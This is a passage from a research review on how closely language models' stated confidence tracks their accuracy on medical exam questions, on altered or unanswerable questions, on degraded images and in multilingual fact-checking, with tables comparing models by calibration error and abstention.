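|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.0 | 72.8 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4 | 84.0 | 30.8 | 24.1 |
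| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 |

GPT-4o never gave a rating of 70 or below. GPT-4 rated its chances below 20 on 65% of the questions it got right and on 63% of those it got wrong. Taken at face value, its ratings were underconfident by more than 50 points. Their standard deviation was about 40, which suggests GPT-4 mostly gave either very low or very high numbers. It may have been rating something other than its chance of picking the right answer, such as whether an AI should be answering psychiatric questions.

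For GPT-3.5, the abstract reports a weak inverse correlation between confidence and accuracy, but the results table shows a weak positive one (r = 0.21). For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the correlations were indistinguishable from zero. The study could easily have missed a small effect, since GPT-4o got only 19 questions wrong and GPT-4 only 24. It also can't show whether asking for the rating before the answer explains the lack of a strong correlation, because the researchers didn't ask the same models for a rating after the answer.

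### Six models on the same 2,000 questions

Boie and colleagues used MedMCQA, a public collection of more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties and asked the models for their confidence after each answer. Of the six models, only GPT-4o dated from 2024.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy rank | ECE | Calibration rank |
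|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 1 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 2 | 0.094 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 3 | 0.060 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 4 | 0.091 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 5 | 0.127 | 6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 6 | 0.092 | 4 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third in accuracy and first in calibration. Its accuracy matched GPT-5-mini's to one decimal place, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was a third lower, so accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration on these questions.

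Some of these differences are less certain than the ranks imply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.003 apart, and a different draw of questions could easily reverse them. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 are equally close together. In effect, there are two well-calibrated models, three mediocre ones, and GPT-4o in a group of its own. The small gaps also weaken the paper's conclusion that calibration improves with size within the GPT-5 series. GPT-5 was better calibrated than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini was no better calibrated than GPT-5-nano, although its accuracy was 4 points higher.

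All six ECEs are probably too high, because each is an average of the ECEs for individual specialties. Small samples bias ECE upward, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 100 questions, split evenly between 85%, 90% and 95% confidence, its ECE would average about 0.04 with a separate bin for each rating. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.060 may be noise, but GPT-4o's 0.127 is too large for noise alone to explain.

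A model that gets 95% of its answers right while stating 85% confidence in each has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, though only one in twenty of its answers is wrong. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply a confidently wrong recommendation in at least one decision out of ten, contrary to Boie and colleagues' interpretation.

### Differences between specialties

Boie and colleagues describe the range in average ECE, from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, as a threefold difference. That ratio is unreliable because the samples are small. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy will often be off by 3 points and sometimes by 6. Comparing the best and worst of 20 specialties also exaggerates the spread. Using six models doesn't help much, because they all answered the same 100 questions and an unusually hard set would make all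 six look worse.

Even so, chance alone is unlikely to produce an ECE of 0.141. The most likely reason for the overconfidence in social and preventive medicine is that the models got more of those questions wrong without lowering their confidence to match. If a model states about 95% confidence in every subject, its overconfidence in each specialty depends only on how often it answers incorrectly there.

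The reason accuracy differs is less clear. Boie and colleagues suggest that fields built on recognising visual patterns may be common in the training data and have clear-cut answers, while questions about preventive medicine depend more on context and may have debatable answer keys. They didn't test this explanation or control for question difficulty. A faulty answer key would make models look overconfident even when they were right.

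Results from other exams don't fully fit the explanation. In the comparison by Omar and colleagues, GPT-4o got 84.4% right in psychiatry but 70.9% in both internal medicine and surgery, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did far better in psychiatry. Yet Hanss and colleagues point out that the reliability of psychiatric diagnoses is a long-standing problem. Psychiatry exams may ask easier questions. These studies don't yet establish that models' confidence is better calibrated in one branch of medicine than another, but good average calibration across specialties doesn't guarantee good calibration in each. A hospital department that wants to rely on a model's confidence would need to test the model in that department's specialty, with well over 100 questions.

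### Three models from 2026 on a dental exam

Adıgüzel (2026), in *Accuracy, Self-Reported Confidence, and Overconfidence of Large Language Models in Endodontics*, tested newer models on 123 questions about root-canal dentistry from the Turkish specialty exams of 2017 to 2026. In April 2026, Adıgüzel asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each question once in Turkish, requesting an answer letter and a confidence percentage with no explanation.

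| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Wrong answers | Wrong answers given at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 99.5 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5.3 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 13 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 29 | 0 |

Gemini and GPT-5.3 were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.3's stated confidence was much more useful. Gemini stated exactly 100% confidence in at least three-quarters of its answers, and its ratings would have given a dentist no warning about any of its 12 errors. GPT-5.3's average confidence was within 2 percentage points of its accuracy.

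Adıgüzel counts a response as overconfident if it is wrong and has a confidence of at least 90%. A model could avoid overconfident responses entirely by never going above 89%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated a quarter of its answers (about 31) at 90% or higher, and all of them were right. If its ratings were unrelated to accuracy, the chance of this would be well under one in a thousand. GPT-5.3's ratings were also informative, though less so. At most 8% of the answers it rated 90% or higher were wrong, compared with at least 20% of the others.

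The sample is small and covers one branch of dentistry in one language, and another run could give different answers. But the results show that a current model's stated confidence can be useful on exam questions, which is hard to say of any model in the 2024 comparison. Claude had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest confidence, which goes against the idea that the least accurate model is always the most confident.

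The results fit a pattern in how each developer's models use the confidence scale, which seems to last over several generations of models. Google's Gemini had the highest average confidence of the 12 models tested by Omar and colleagues, and Boie and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 overconfident. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% on most questions outside medicine too. The Claude models in these studies stated lower confidence. A stated confidence of 95% may therefore not mean the same thing for models from different companies.

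### What has improved since 2024

The cleanest comparison over time is between GPT-4o and GPT-5, because Boie and colleagues gave them the same questions and prompts. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 91.1%, and ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.063. The higher accuracy could account for much of the fall in ECE. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every confidence level and GPT-5 had stated exactly the same confidence, the 5.4-point gain in accuracy alone would have cut ECE to about 0.073. Confidence may have changed as well, since Tahermazandarani and colleagues found GPT-5 slightly underconfident on similar questions.

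High scores also limit how much overconfidence can be measured. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can't be overconfident by more than 10 points on average, even if it states 100% confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to stating 100% every time on the Turkish exam and was overconfident by only 9 points.

Calibration is worse on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. Scale AI compares models' stated confidence on it with their accuracy, using a measure that resembles ECE but gives large gaps more weight. In February 2026, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro got 46% right and had a calibration error of 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with an error of 46 points, and GPT-5 Pro got 32% right with an error of 49. Weaker models had errors of around 80 points. Wrong answers in the exam's key may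 explain some of this, because a model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question looks overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in the key could be wrong. But the calibration errors are too large for this to be the main cause.

Stated confidence may not track accuracy on hard medical questions, at least for small models. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested several ways of improving stated confidence in two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, that answered questions about medical images. On MedXpertQA, a question set that requires several steps of clinical reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance with any of the methods.

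Calibration on ordinary exam questions has improved, but there is less evidence on discrimination, and it is more mixed. Boie and colleagues report ECE but not AUROC, and the dental exam gave opposite results for Claude and Gemini.

### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the Turkish study and published health results for them, but the headline figures don't measure whether stated confidence tracks accuracy. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, up from 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This test grades replies to clinicians against lists of criteria and adjusts the scores for length. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI counts "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" as part of progress in health. A grader can reward a reply for sounding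 suitably cautious, but this doesn't show whether the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports higher HealthBench scores than for earlier Claude models. It also reports an almost perfect score for Opus 5 on a test called "overconfidence", but that test measures whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar computer command.

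Anthropic's results on general factual questions are more relevant. Opus 5 had to answer without web search but could decline. Its accuracy was 11 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6 points higher, because it declined less often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a similar change between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1's net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower. These results, though not specifically medical, give some reason to doubt that a model that can answer more questions will automatically be more careful with the ones it can't.

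### Why exams are a narrow test

Exam questions contain all the information needed to answer them and little else, but real patients leave things out, contradict themselves and have test results that don't fit. *Large language models in healthcare*, a literature review, concludes that exam-style scores provide little information about how models handle such cases. It also finds that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

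Exams often reward guessing. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* tested whether four models could raise their marks on the Spanish residency exam by skipping the questions they were least confident about. Skipping never raised their marks, even though the exam deducts marks for wrong answers. When the models' confidence was below 90%, their accuracy was mostly under 50%, but answering still scored better than skipping. In a clinic, an answer that is more likely wrong than right could be much worse than no answer. The same study compared Google's MedGemma-27B, which is adapted for medicine, with the ordinary Gemma-3-27B. MedGemma was less confident and had a slightly lower ECE, but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower, so it got a lower exam mark.

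The models may also have seen the questions before. The psychiatry questions used by Hanss and colleagues were available online from 2020, before OpenAI released any of the three models. A model that has memorized an answer may be both right and confident for reasons that won't help with a new patient. The Spanish study eases this concern somewhat. All four of its models were at least as accurate on the 2025 exam, which came out after they did, as on older exams, and their average confidence hardly changed. But one exam isn't conclusive, since the 2025 questions may just have been easier.

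Results outside the exam format are no better. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models explained radiology to patients and rated their own certainty. The correlation between certainty and accuracy never exceeded 0.124. The models expressed high confidence in 88% of the answers that received the lowest grade, ranging from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for xAI's Grok. These were older models, so newer ones may do better. Free-text explanations are also harder to mark than exam answers because they can be partly right, and it is then unclear what a single percentage means.

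Doctors also have to manage uncertainty before they reach a final answer. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test of several models on 29 written cases. The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but they were poor at listing other plausible diagnoses and continuing to consider them as new information came in. High confidence in the final answer doesn't show whether a model considered the alternatives.

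Finally, exam boards guarantee that one of the listed options is right. They can annul faulty questions, as the Turkish board did with an endodontics question in 2017, and Adıgüzel left that question out of the test. A properly checked exam doesn't penalize a model for always picking an option with high confidence, but patients can ask questions that have no good answer.

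## Do models notice when a medical question cannot be answered?

Researchers deliberately alter ordinary medical questions so that none of the listed options is guaranteed to be right, then see how models respond. A model can show that it has noticed the problem by declining to answer, if the format allows it, or by picking an option and stating low confidence. Some tests record only the model's choice, not its confidence.

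### Ways to spoil a question

| Change to the question | Good response | Other possible reason for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the right option and let the model decline | Decline | A remaining option may be defensible |
| Replace the right option with "none of the above" | Pick "none of the above" | Ruling out every option is harder than spotting the best one |
| Ask about something invented, or garble the question | Reply that it has no answer | The model may treat the question as hypothetical |
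| Withhold clinical findings | Ask for them, or lower confidence | The remaining findings may be enough |
| Degrade a medical image | Lower confidence as accuracy falls | The image may still be readable |

The evidence is weakest for cases where findings are withheld from the model. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 models. They are getting better at diagnosis when given comprehensive information, but they still do poorly at listing the plausible diagnoses when information is lacking. A doctor would also do worse with less information, so the result doesn't show whether the models noticed that something was missing.

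### MetaMedQA

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues published the MetaMedQA benchmark in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. The benchmark has 1,373 questions in the style of the American licensing exam. Each has four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

One of the ordinary options is right for 1,096 of MetaMedQA's questions. For another 115, the right choice is "None of the above", and a model's missing-answer recall is the share of these it gets right. For the other 162, the right choice is "I don't know or cannot answer", and a model's unknown recall is the share of these it gets right. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes MetaMedQA, describes the added questions as unanswerable, ambiguous or fictional. One hundred of them are about the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't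 exist.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalysed the benchmark with two OpenAI models, the small gpt-4.1-nano and the much stronger gpt-5.5. For each question, the models gave an answer and a confidence figure, and judged whether they needed more information. Four months later, *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and asked for a probability for every option.

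| | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 56.4 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| Mean confidence (%) | 79.7 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 | 0.146 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 | 0.801 |
| Missing-answer recall (%) | 19.1 | 67.8 | 73.9 |
| Unknown recall (%) | 25.9 | 56.2 | 8.6 |

The reanalysis argues that metacognition involves separate abilities, and that a model could be good at one and bad at another. It distinguishes four: giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, noticing that the right option is missing, recognising that a question has no answer, and abstaining.

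The two models in the reanalysis are weak evidence for this, because gpt-5.5 beat gpt-4.1-nano on every measure in the table. GPT-6 Sol is a better example. Its AUROC was close to gpt-5.5's and it spotted slightly more missing answers, but it recognised only 14 of the 162 unanswerable questions, while gpt-5.5 recognised 91. An AUROC of about 0.8 is also hard to reconcile with Griot and colleagues' claim that models lack metacognition, although they were describing an earlier generation that included GPT-4o.

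Even so, gpt-5.5 did worst on the questions where a reader would most need a warning. Its overall score and two recall figures imply that it got about 91% of the ordinary questions right. It made about half of its errors on the other 277 questions, which were a fifth of the test. Its average confidence was still high on the questions it got wrong.

Prompt wording probably explains much of the difference between gpt-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho didn't tell GPT-6 Sol that some questions might be unanswerable. They point out that in the original study, GPT-4o's unknown recall was 3.7% with a plain prompt but between 44% and 52% with prompts that gave this warning. In the reanalysis, models had to judge whether more information was needed, which may have hinted that some questions were unanswerable. Even gpt-4.1-nano, a small model, had seven times GPT-4o's unknown recall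 with the plain prompt.

The answer key is also debatable for questions about the Glianorex, a fictional organ. *Jev in Medicine* mainly studies Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that only assigns probabilities to options listed in advance and generates no text. On the 100 Glianorex questions, Jev chose an ordinary option 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know or cannot answer" 10 times. "None of the above" is a reasonable reply to a question about an organ that doesn't exist, but it counts as wrong on the benchmark.

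*Could you be wrong* (2025) objects to the multiple-choice format because, it argues, metacognition means critically evaluating one's own thoughts. In its example, ChatGPT answered a question about the fictional organ. When the user then asked "could you be wrong", its reply identified the question as hypothetical and explained which real medical facts the first answer was modelled on. The model could apparently detect that something was odd, but its first answer didn't mention it. A single example can't show how often this happens, or how often the same follow-up would make a model doubt a correct answer.

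### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models then answered both versions of those 68, reasoning step by step.

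All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each got 63 of the 68 original questions right, but DeepSeek-R1 got 57 of the changed versions right and Gemini only 40. GPT-4o fell from 58 to 33, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through a case would score the same on both versions, so the drop suggests that it relies on familiar patterns. But the two versions require somewhat different reasoning. On the original, a model only has to find the most plausible option. To justify choosing "None of the other answers", it has to be sure that every other option is wrong. That is harder when a question asks for the best next step, as many medical questions do, because the second-best option may look acceptable.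 The study didn't measure the models' confidence, so it can't show whether they had low confidence in their wrong answers.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues did collect confidence. They tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, the collection of Indian entrance exam questions. In one experiment, they replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that option as the right choice. Their main measure of harm is the unsafe confident error rate:

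unsafe confident error rate = wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence ÷ all questions

A model can lower this rate by answering correctly, by abstaining when it should, or by stating less than 80% confidence in its wrong answers.

| Model | Chose "Insufficient information" (%) | Mean confidence, original → changed (%) | Unsafe confident error rate, original → changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
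| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 90.9 → 86.3 | 18.0 → 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8 | 90.1 → 87.1 | 24.8 → 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 49.8 → 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 80.9 → 69.1 | 3.4 → 18.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6 | 90.8 → 97.0 | 22.2 → 82.8 |

A model that picked one of the four options at random would have chosen "Insufficient information" 25% of the time. Three of the five models chose it less often, including GPT-5, which was the most accurate on the original questions.

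GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 80.8% of the changed questions, but it stated at least 80% confidence in fewer than a quarter of those picks. GPT-4o abstained twice as often as GPT-5 but stated at least 80% confidence in more than two-thirds of its wrong picks. GPT-4o therefore looks better on abstentions, but GPT-5 would be much safer for someone who ignored every answer below 80% confidence. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B became more confident when the right answer was removed.

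The LLaMA-3 figures need some caution because the paper gives the model's rate of wrong picks as 79.8%, which is lower than its rate of *confident* wrong answers. Abstentions and wrong picks add up to only 95.4%, so the rate of confident wrong answers may include replies that fit neither category.

A low abstention rate in this experiment is also weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it looks, because "Insufficient information" is not true of most of the changed questions. The case description still contains everything needed to work out the answer, but that answer is not among the options. A model that knew the answer might reject "Insufficient information" as false and pick the nearest alternative. Some of the alternatives may also be defensible. Bedi and colleagues excluded 32 of their 100 changed questions from the test set after a clinician checked them, while Tahermazandarani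 and colleagues describe no such check on theirs.

A second experiment left the questions and options intact but added a warning. The mildest warning said that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Accuracy barely changed in the results, although the abstract reports that it fell as uncertainty increased. With the strongest warning, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.4% for GPT-4o, from 82.8% to 83.6% for GPT-5 and from 70.6% to 68.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Confidence fell by 4 points for GPT-4o-mini and by about 1 point for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

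Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the steady confidence as a failure to take in the warning. But the warning was false, because the researchers hadn't removed any clinical details. If a model was right as often as before, its confidence didn't need to fall, except to correct existing overconfidence.

### Degraded images

In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 24,894 question-answer pairs to test whether models respond when a medical image is damaged and may contain less usable information. They took existing questions and applied 18 kinds of damage to the images, such as noise, motion blur and the streaks that appear in a CT scan made from too few measurements. Three radiologists set two levels of severity for each kind, a milder one that leaves the diagnostic features intact and a more severe one that makes a diagnosis difficult but still feasible. The radiologists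 also reviewed the results and discarded about 8% of the pairs, either because the damage had destroyed the necessary features or because the text alone gave away the answer.

The 40 models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten models specialised for medicine. Liu and colleagues measured confidence by sample consistency rather than by asking for a number. Each model answered each question ten times, and its confidence was

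confidence = 1 − H ÷ log K

where K is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's ten answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1. With four options, nine answers of A and one of B give 0.77, and an even split between A and B gives 0.5.

Liu and colleagues then calculate each model's overconfidence gap. If a model is less accurate on badly degraded images than on clean ones, but its gap is the same or larger, they call this an "AI Dunning-Kruger effect". The section on weaker models discusses whether that name fits. They report that all the models showed the effect and that the gap tended to widen as the images got worse. In their illustration, a model finds a liver lesion in a clean CT scan but misses it, with similarly high confidence, in a degraded version where it is still visible.

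Across the 40 models, average accuracy on degraded images was 36.6%, only about 3 points lower than on clean ones, although the abstract describes a "severe accuracy collapse". That average combines both levels of damage, so the drop at the severe level alone was probably larger. Under the definition, a model would show the effect if its accuracy fell by a single point while its confidence stayed constant. The models also got most of the questions wrong on clean images, so poor image quality can't explain most of their errors.

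This result also depends on measuring confidence by how consistently a model repeats its answer. A model that tends to answer "no lesion" whenever it can't see one will give the same answer ten times and so score as fully confident, even if it would have said that the image was poor. Damaging the images didn't make the models' answers vary enough to reflect the lost accuracy, but the same models might have stated lower confidence if asked for a number.

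### Judging what new information changes

Doctors often have to decide how much a new finding should change their minds. Medical schools test this with script concordance questions. For example, students might read about a patient with a suspected lung infection, learn that the chest X-ray is clear, and judge how this changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. In the usual format, they choose a rating from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely), and each rating earns credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose it.

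*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* is an early version of a study by McCoy and colleagues, who assembled 750 such questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest of the first four models, at 63.6%. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%.

PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the final version, which covers ten models and appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

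The models lost points partly by choosing extreme ratings too often. McCoy and colleagues write that the models were "failing to recognize when new information should not alter clinical hypotheses". This resembles the failure to choose "none of the above". A question that presents a new finding implies that the finding matters, just as a list of options implies that one of them is right, and the models tended to answer as if these implications were true.

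PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty, since the models tuned for reasoning overused strong ratings. The scores only partly support this, because o3 is also a reasoning model and scored highest.

### A habit of picking an option?

Exams often reward guessing, so a model may have learned to always pick the most plausible option. It may do this even when it could detect that a question has been changed so that no option is right. To test for this habit, researchers can check that the model answers the original question correctly, tell it that the changed version may have no right option, and see whether its choices change.

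Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and let the models reply "ABSTAIN". In mathematics, a model can work out the answer and check whether it is listed. The study analyzed only the questions that each model had answered correctly in every run of the original version, so inability to solve the questions is unlikely to explain the failures.

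When explicitly told to abstain if no option was valid, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. The rate was 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano. The models did much worse without this instruction. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of its reliably solved questions when the prompt described only the penalty for wrong answers, and on 9.1% when it also mentioned that there might be no valid option. Telling models to abstain when uncertain had little effect on Gemini (32.5%) and made GPT-4.1-mini worse. This suggests that the models mostly failed to account for the possibility that every option was wrong, rather than being unsure of their choices.

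Varying the penalty for a wrong answer changed most models' error rates by less than 2 percentage points. A right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one usually lost 1, so picking an option was worthwhile if a model estimated more than a 20% chance that it was right. If the reward stays at 4 points, a penalty of half a point lowers that threshold to 11%, and a penalty of 2 points raises it to 33%. A model that took the penalty into account should therefore have abstained more often as the penalty grew.

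GPT-4o's much higher unknown recall after a warning is similar evidence from medicine. Low scores on such tests therefore partly reflect a habit of answering, which a sentence in the prompt can partly override. Even with the warning, GPT-4o missed about half of the unanswerable questions. Kim and Jung also ran a smaller test on 340 questions from many subjects, in which GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, despite the explicit instruction.

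GPT-6 Sol's probabilities suggest that its problem goes beyond the choice of option. If it had noticed that a question was unanswerable and picked an option only because the format seemed to demand one, it could have given that option a low probability. Of its 237 wrong answers on MetaMedQA, 180 had a probability of at least 90%. Only 59 of the 237 were on ordinary questions, so at least 121 of the 178 wrong answers on questions where no ordinary option was right had a probability of 90% or more. In giving probabilities, as in choosing options, GPT-6 Sol may have assumed that a right answer existed and estimated which one the examiner had in mind, but such a probability would still not help a patient who relied on it.

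Models' habit of answering unanswerable questions may come partly from people's preference for replies that don't hedge, but Jev's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. TypeSafe AI trained Jev to give probabilities that match how often it is right, not to write text that people prefer, yet it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 10.5% of the unanswerable questions. When it did choose that option, it was right 17 times out of 18. Training on questions that nearly always have an answer could produce the same habit, even in a model that isn't trained on people's preferences.

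The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India that removes most of the incentive to guess. Models diagnose 200 cases, rate their confidence from 0 to 4, and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A right answer given with high confidence earns full points, and a wrong one loses the same number. At a given level of confidence, answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if it is right more than half the time.

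Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points. The best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The most accurate model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got nearly as many cases right as the radiologists, so much of its shortfall in points must come from how it used its confidence ratings and the option to decline. Accuracy has risen quickly on these tests. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% accuracy for the same Gemini model on the first version of RadLE, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

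According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much higher on RadLE 2.0 if they had declined to answer more often. Open models and models specialised for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising which cases to hand over to a radiologist. Meta had recently nearly halved the model's rate of false answers, which The Decoder attributes to the model declining more often. The tendency to guess therefore seems to depend at least partly on how developers train their models.

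## How sure are models when they fact-check claims in many languages?

Qazi and colleagues measured how often nine models gave a firm verdict, rather than a hedged reply, on real claims in 47 languages, and how often those verdicts were right. The smaller models mostly gave more firm verdicts and were wrong more often, which the researchers liken to the Dunning-Kruger effect. But they never asked the models how sure they were, so the results show only how readily each model gave a firm verdict. Few fact-checking studies appear to ask models for a confidence figure, and the ones described below don't compare languages.

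### Claims, models and prompts

Google runs a collection of claims that fact-checking organisations around the world have checked. Qazi and colleagues took 302,288 of them, removed duplicates, and kept only those rated simply true or false, which excluded ratings such as "misleading" or "lacks context". Of the 137,393 claims that remained, 91% were false. They drew 5,000 from these, balancing true and false claims within each language where there were enough true ones. The final set has 2,967 false claims and 2,033 true ones, dated 2009 to 2023 and checked by 174 organisations.

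The models date from 2023 and 2024: Meta's Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral's Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. None of them could search the web. Three of the four prompts imitated an ordinary user by adding "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" to the claim, in the claim's own language. The fourth, always in English, told the model it was a professional fact-checker, gave it ten things to consider, and asked it to pick True, False or Other and explain its choice. o1-preview got only the fact-checker prompt because it was expensive.

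For the ordinary prompts, the annotators' category "Other" covered hedges, replies saying that the model could not check the claim, and replies that were off the point or made no sense. In one hedge, about a claim that mentioned more than R1.3 trillion of infrastructure spending, Llama-70B inferred from the currency that the speaker was South African and replied that the claim was "likely TRUE". The annotators filed this reply under "Other", although it clearly leaned towards a verdict.

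### How often the models gave a verdict

The study's appendix gives the number of definite verdicts for each model and prompt. Dividing by 5,000 gives the certainty rate, the share of claims on which the model committed itself:

| Model | "Is this true?" (%) | "Is this false?" (%) | "True or false?" (%) | Fact-checker prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 64 | 68 | 76 | 88 |
| Llama-13B | 67 | 65 | 74 | 88 |
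| Llama-70B | 52 | 52 | 61 | 69 |
| Mistral-7B | 45 | 40 | 67 | 98 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51 | 46 | 49 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 50 | 61 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 37 | 31 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 44 | 42 | 38 |
| o1-preview | – | – | – | 72 |

Qazi and colleagues report that Llama-7B had a certainty rate of up to 88%, but its selective accuracy (the share of its definite verdicts that were right) was only around 60%. GPT-4o had a certainty rate below 40% but a selective accuracy of up to 89%. The newer o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, had a certainty rate of 72% and a selective accuracy of 84%.

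Llama-7B's 60% is barely better than the 59% that a program would score on this set by calling every claim false, and that program would have a certainty rate of 100%. The comparison is rough, because Llama-7B may have given verdicts on a different mix of true and false claims. Other collections are even more unbalanced. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses a European collection that contains no supported claims in the four languages it studies, so the paper focuses on how accuracy changes between conditions rather than on how high it is.

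The two extreme certainty rates, 88% for Llama-7B and under 40% for GPT-4o, come from the fact-checker prompt, which told models to answer True or False only "when absolutely certain". Compared with the ordinary questions, this prompt lowered the certainty rate slightly for GPT-4o and much more for GPT-3.5, but raised it for the Llama and Mistral models. The Llama and Mistral models may not have followed the instruction, in which case a high certainty rate partly reflects poor instruction-following.

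The format may also have contributed. When asked an ordinary question, a model could write "this is likely false", which the annotators would count as a hedge. The fact-checker prompt required the model to choose one of three labels itself, and a model that would otherwise have written "likely false" may well choose False.

With the ordinary questions, the difference between Llama-7B and GPT-4o shrank from 50 percentage points to between 22 and 34. Mistral-7B gave fewer verdicts than GPT-4o when the question was "Is this false?". Its certainty rate ranged from 40% to 98% on the same 5,000 claims. Since the model was also the same each time, a change of this size must come largely from the wording of the question.

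Every model had its highest selective accuracy with the fact-checker prompt, which Qazi and colleagues attribute to the prompt's structured guidance. The larger models were still more accurate on the claims that every model gave a verdict on. That comparison covers 333 to 846 of the 5,000 claims, depending on the prompt, and these claims were probably easier than average.

### Counting abstentions as successes

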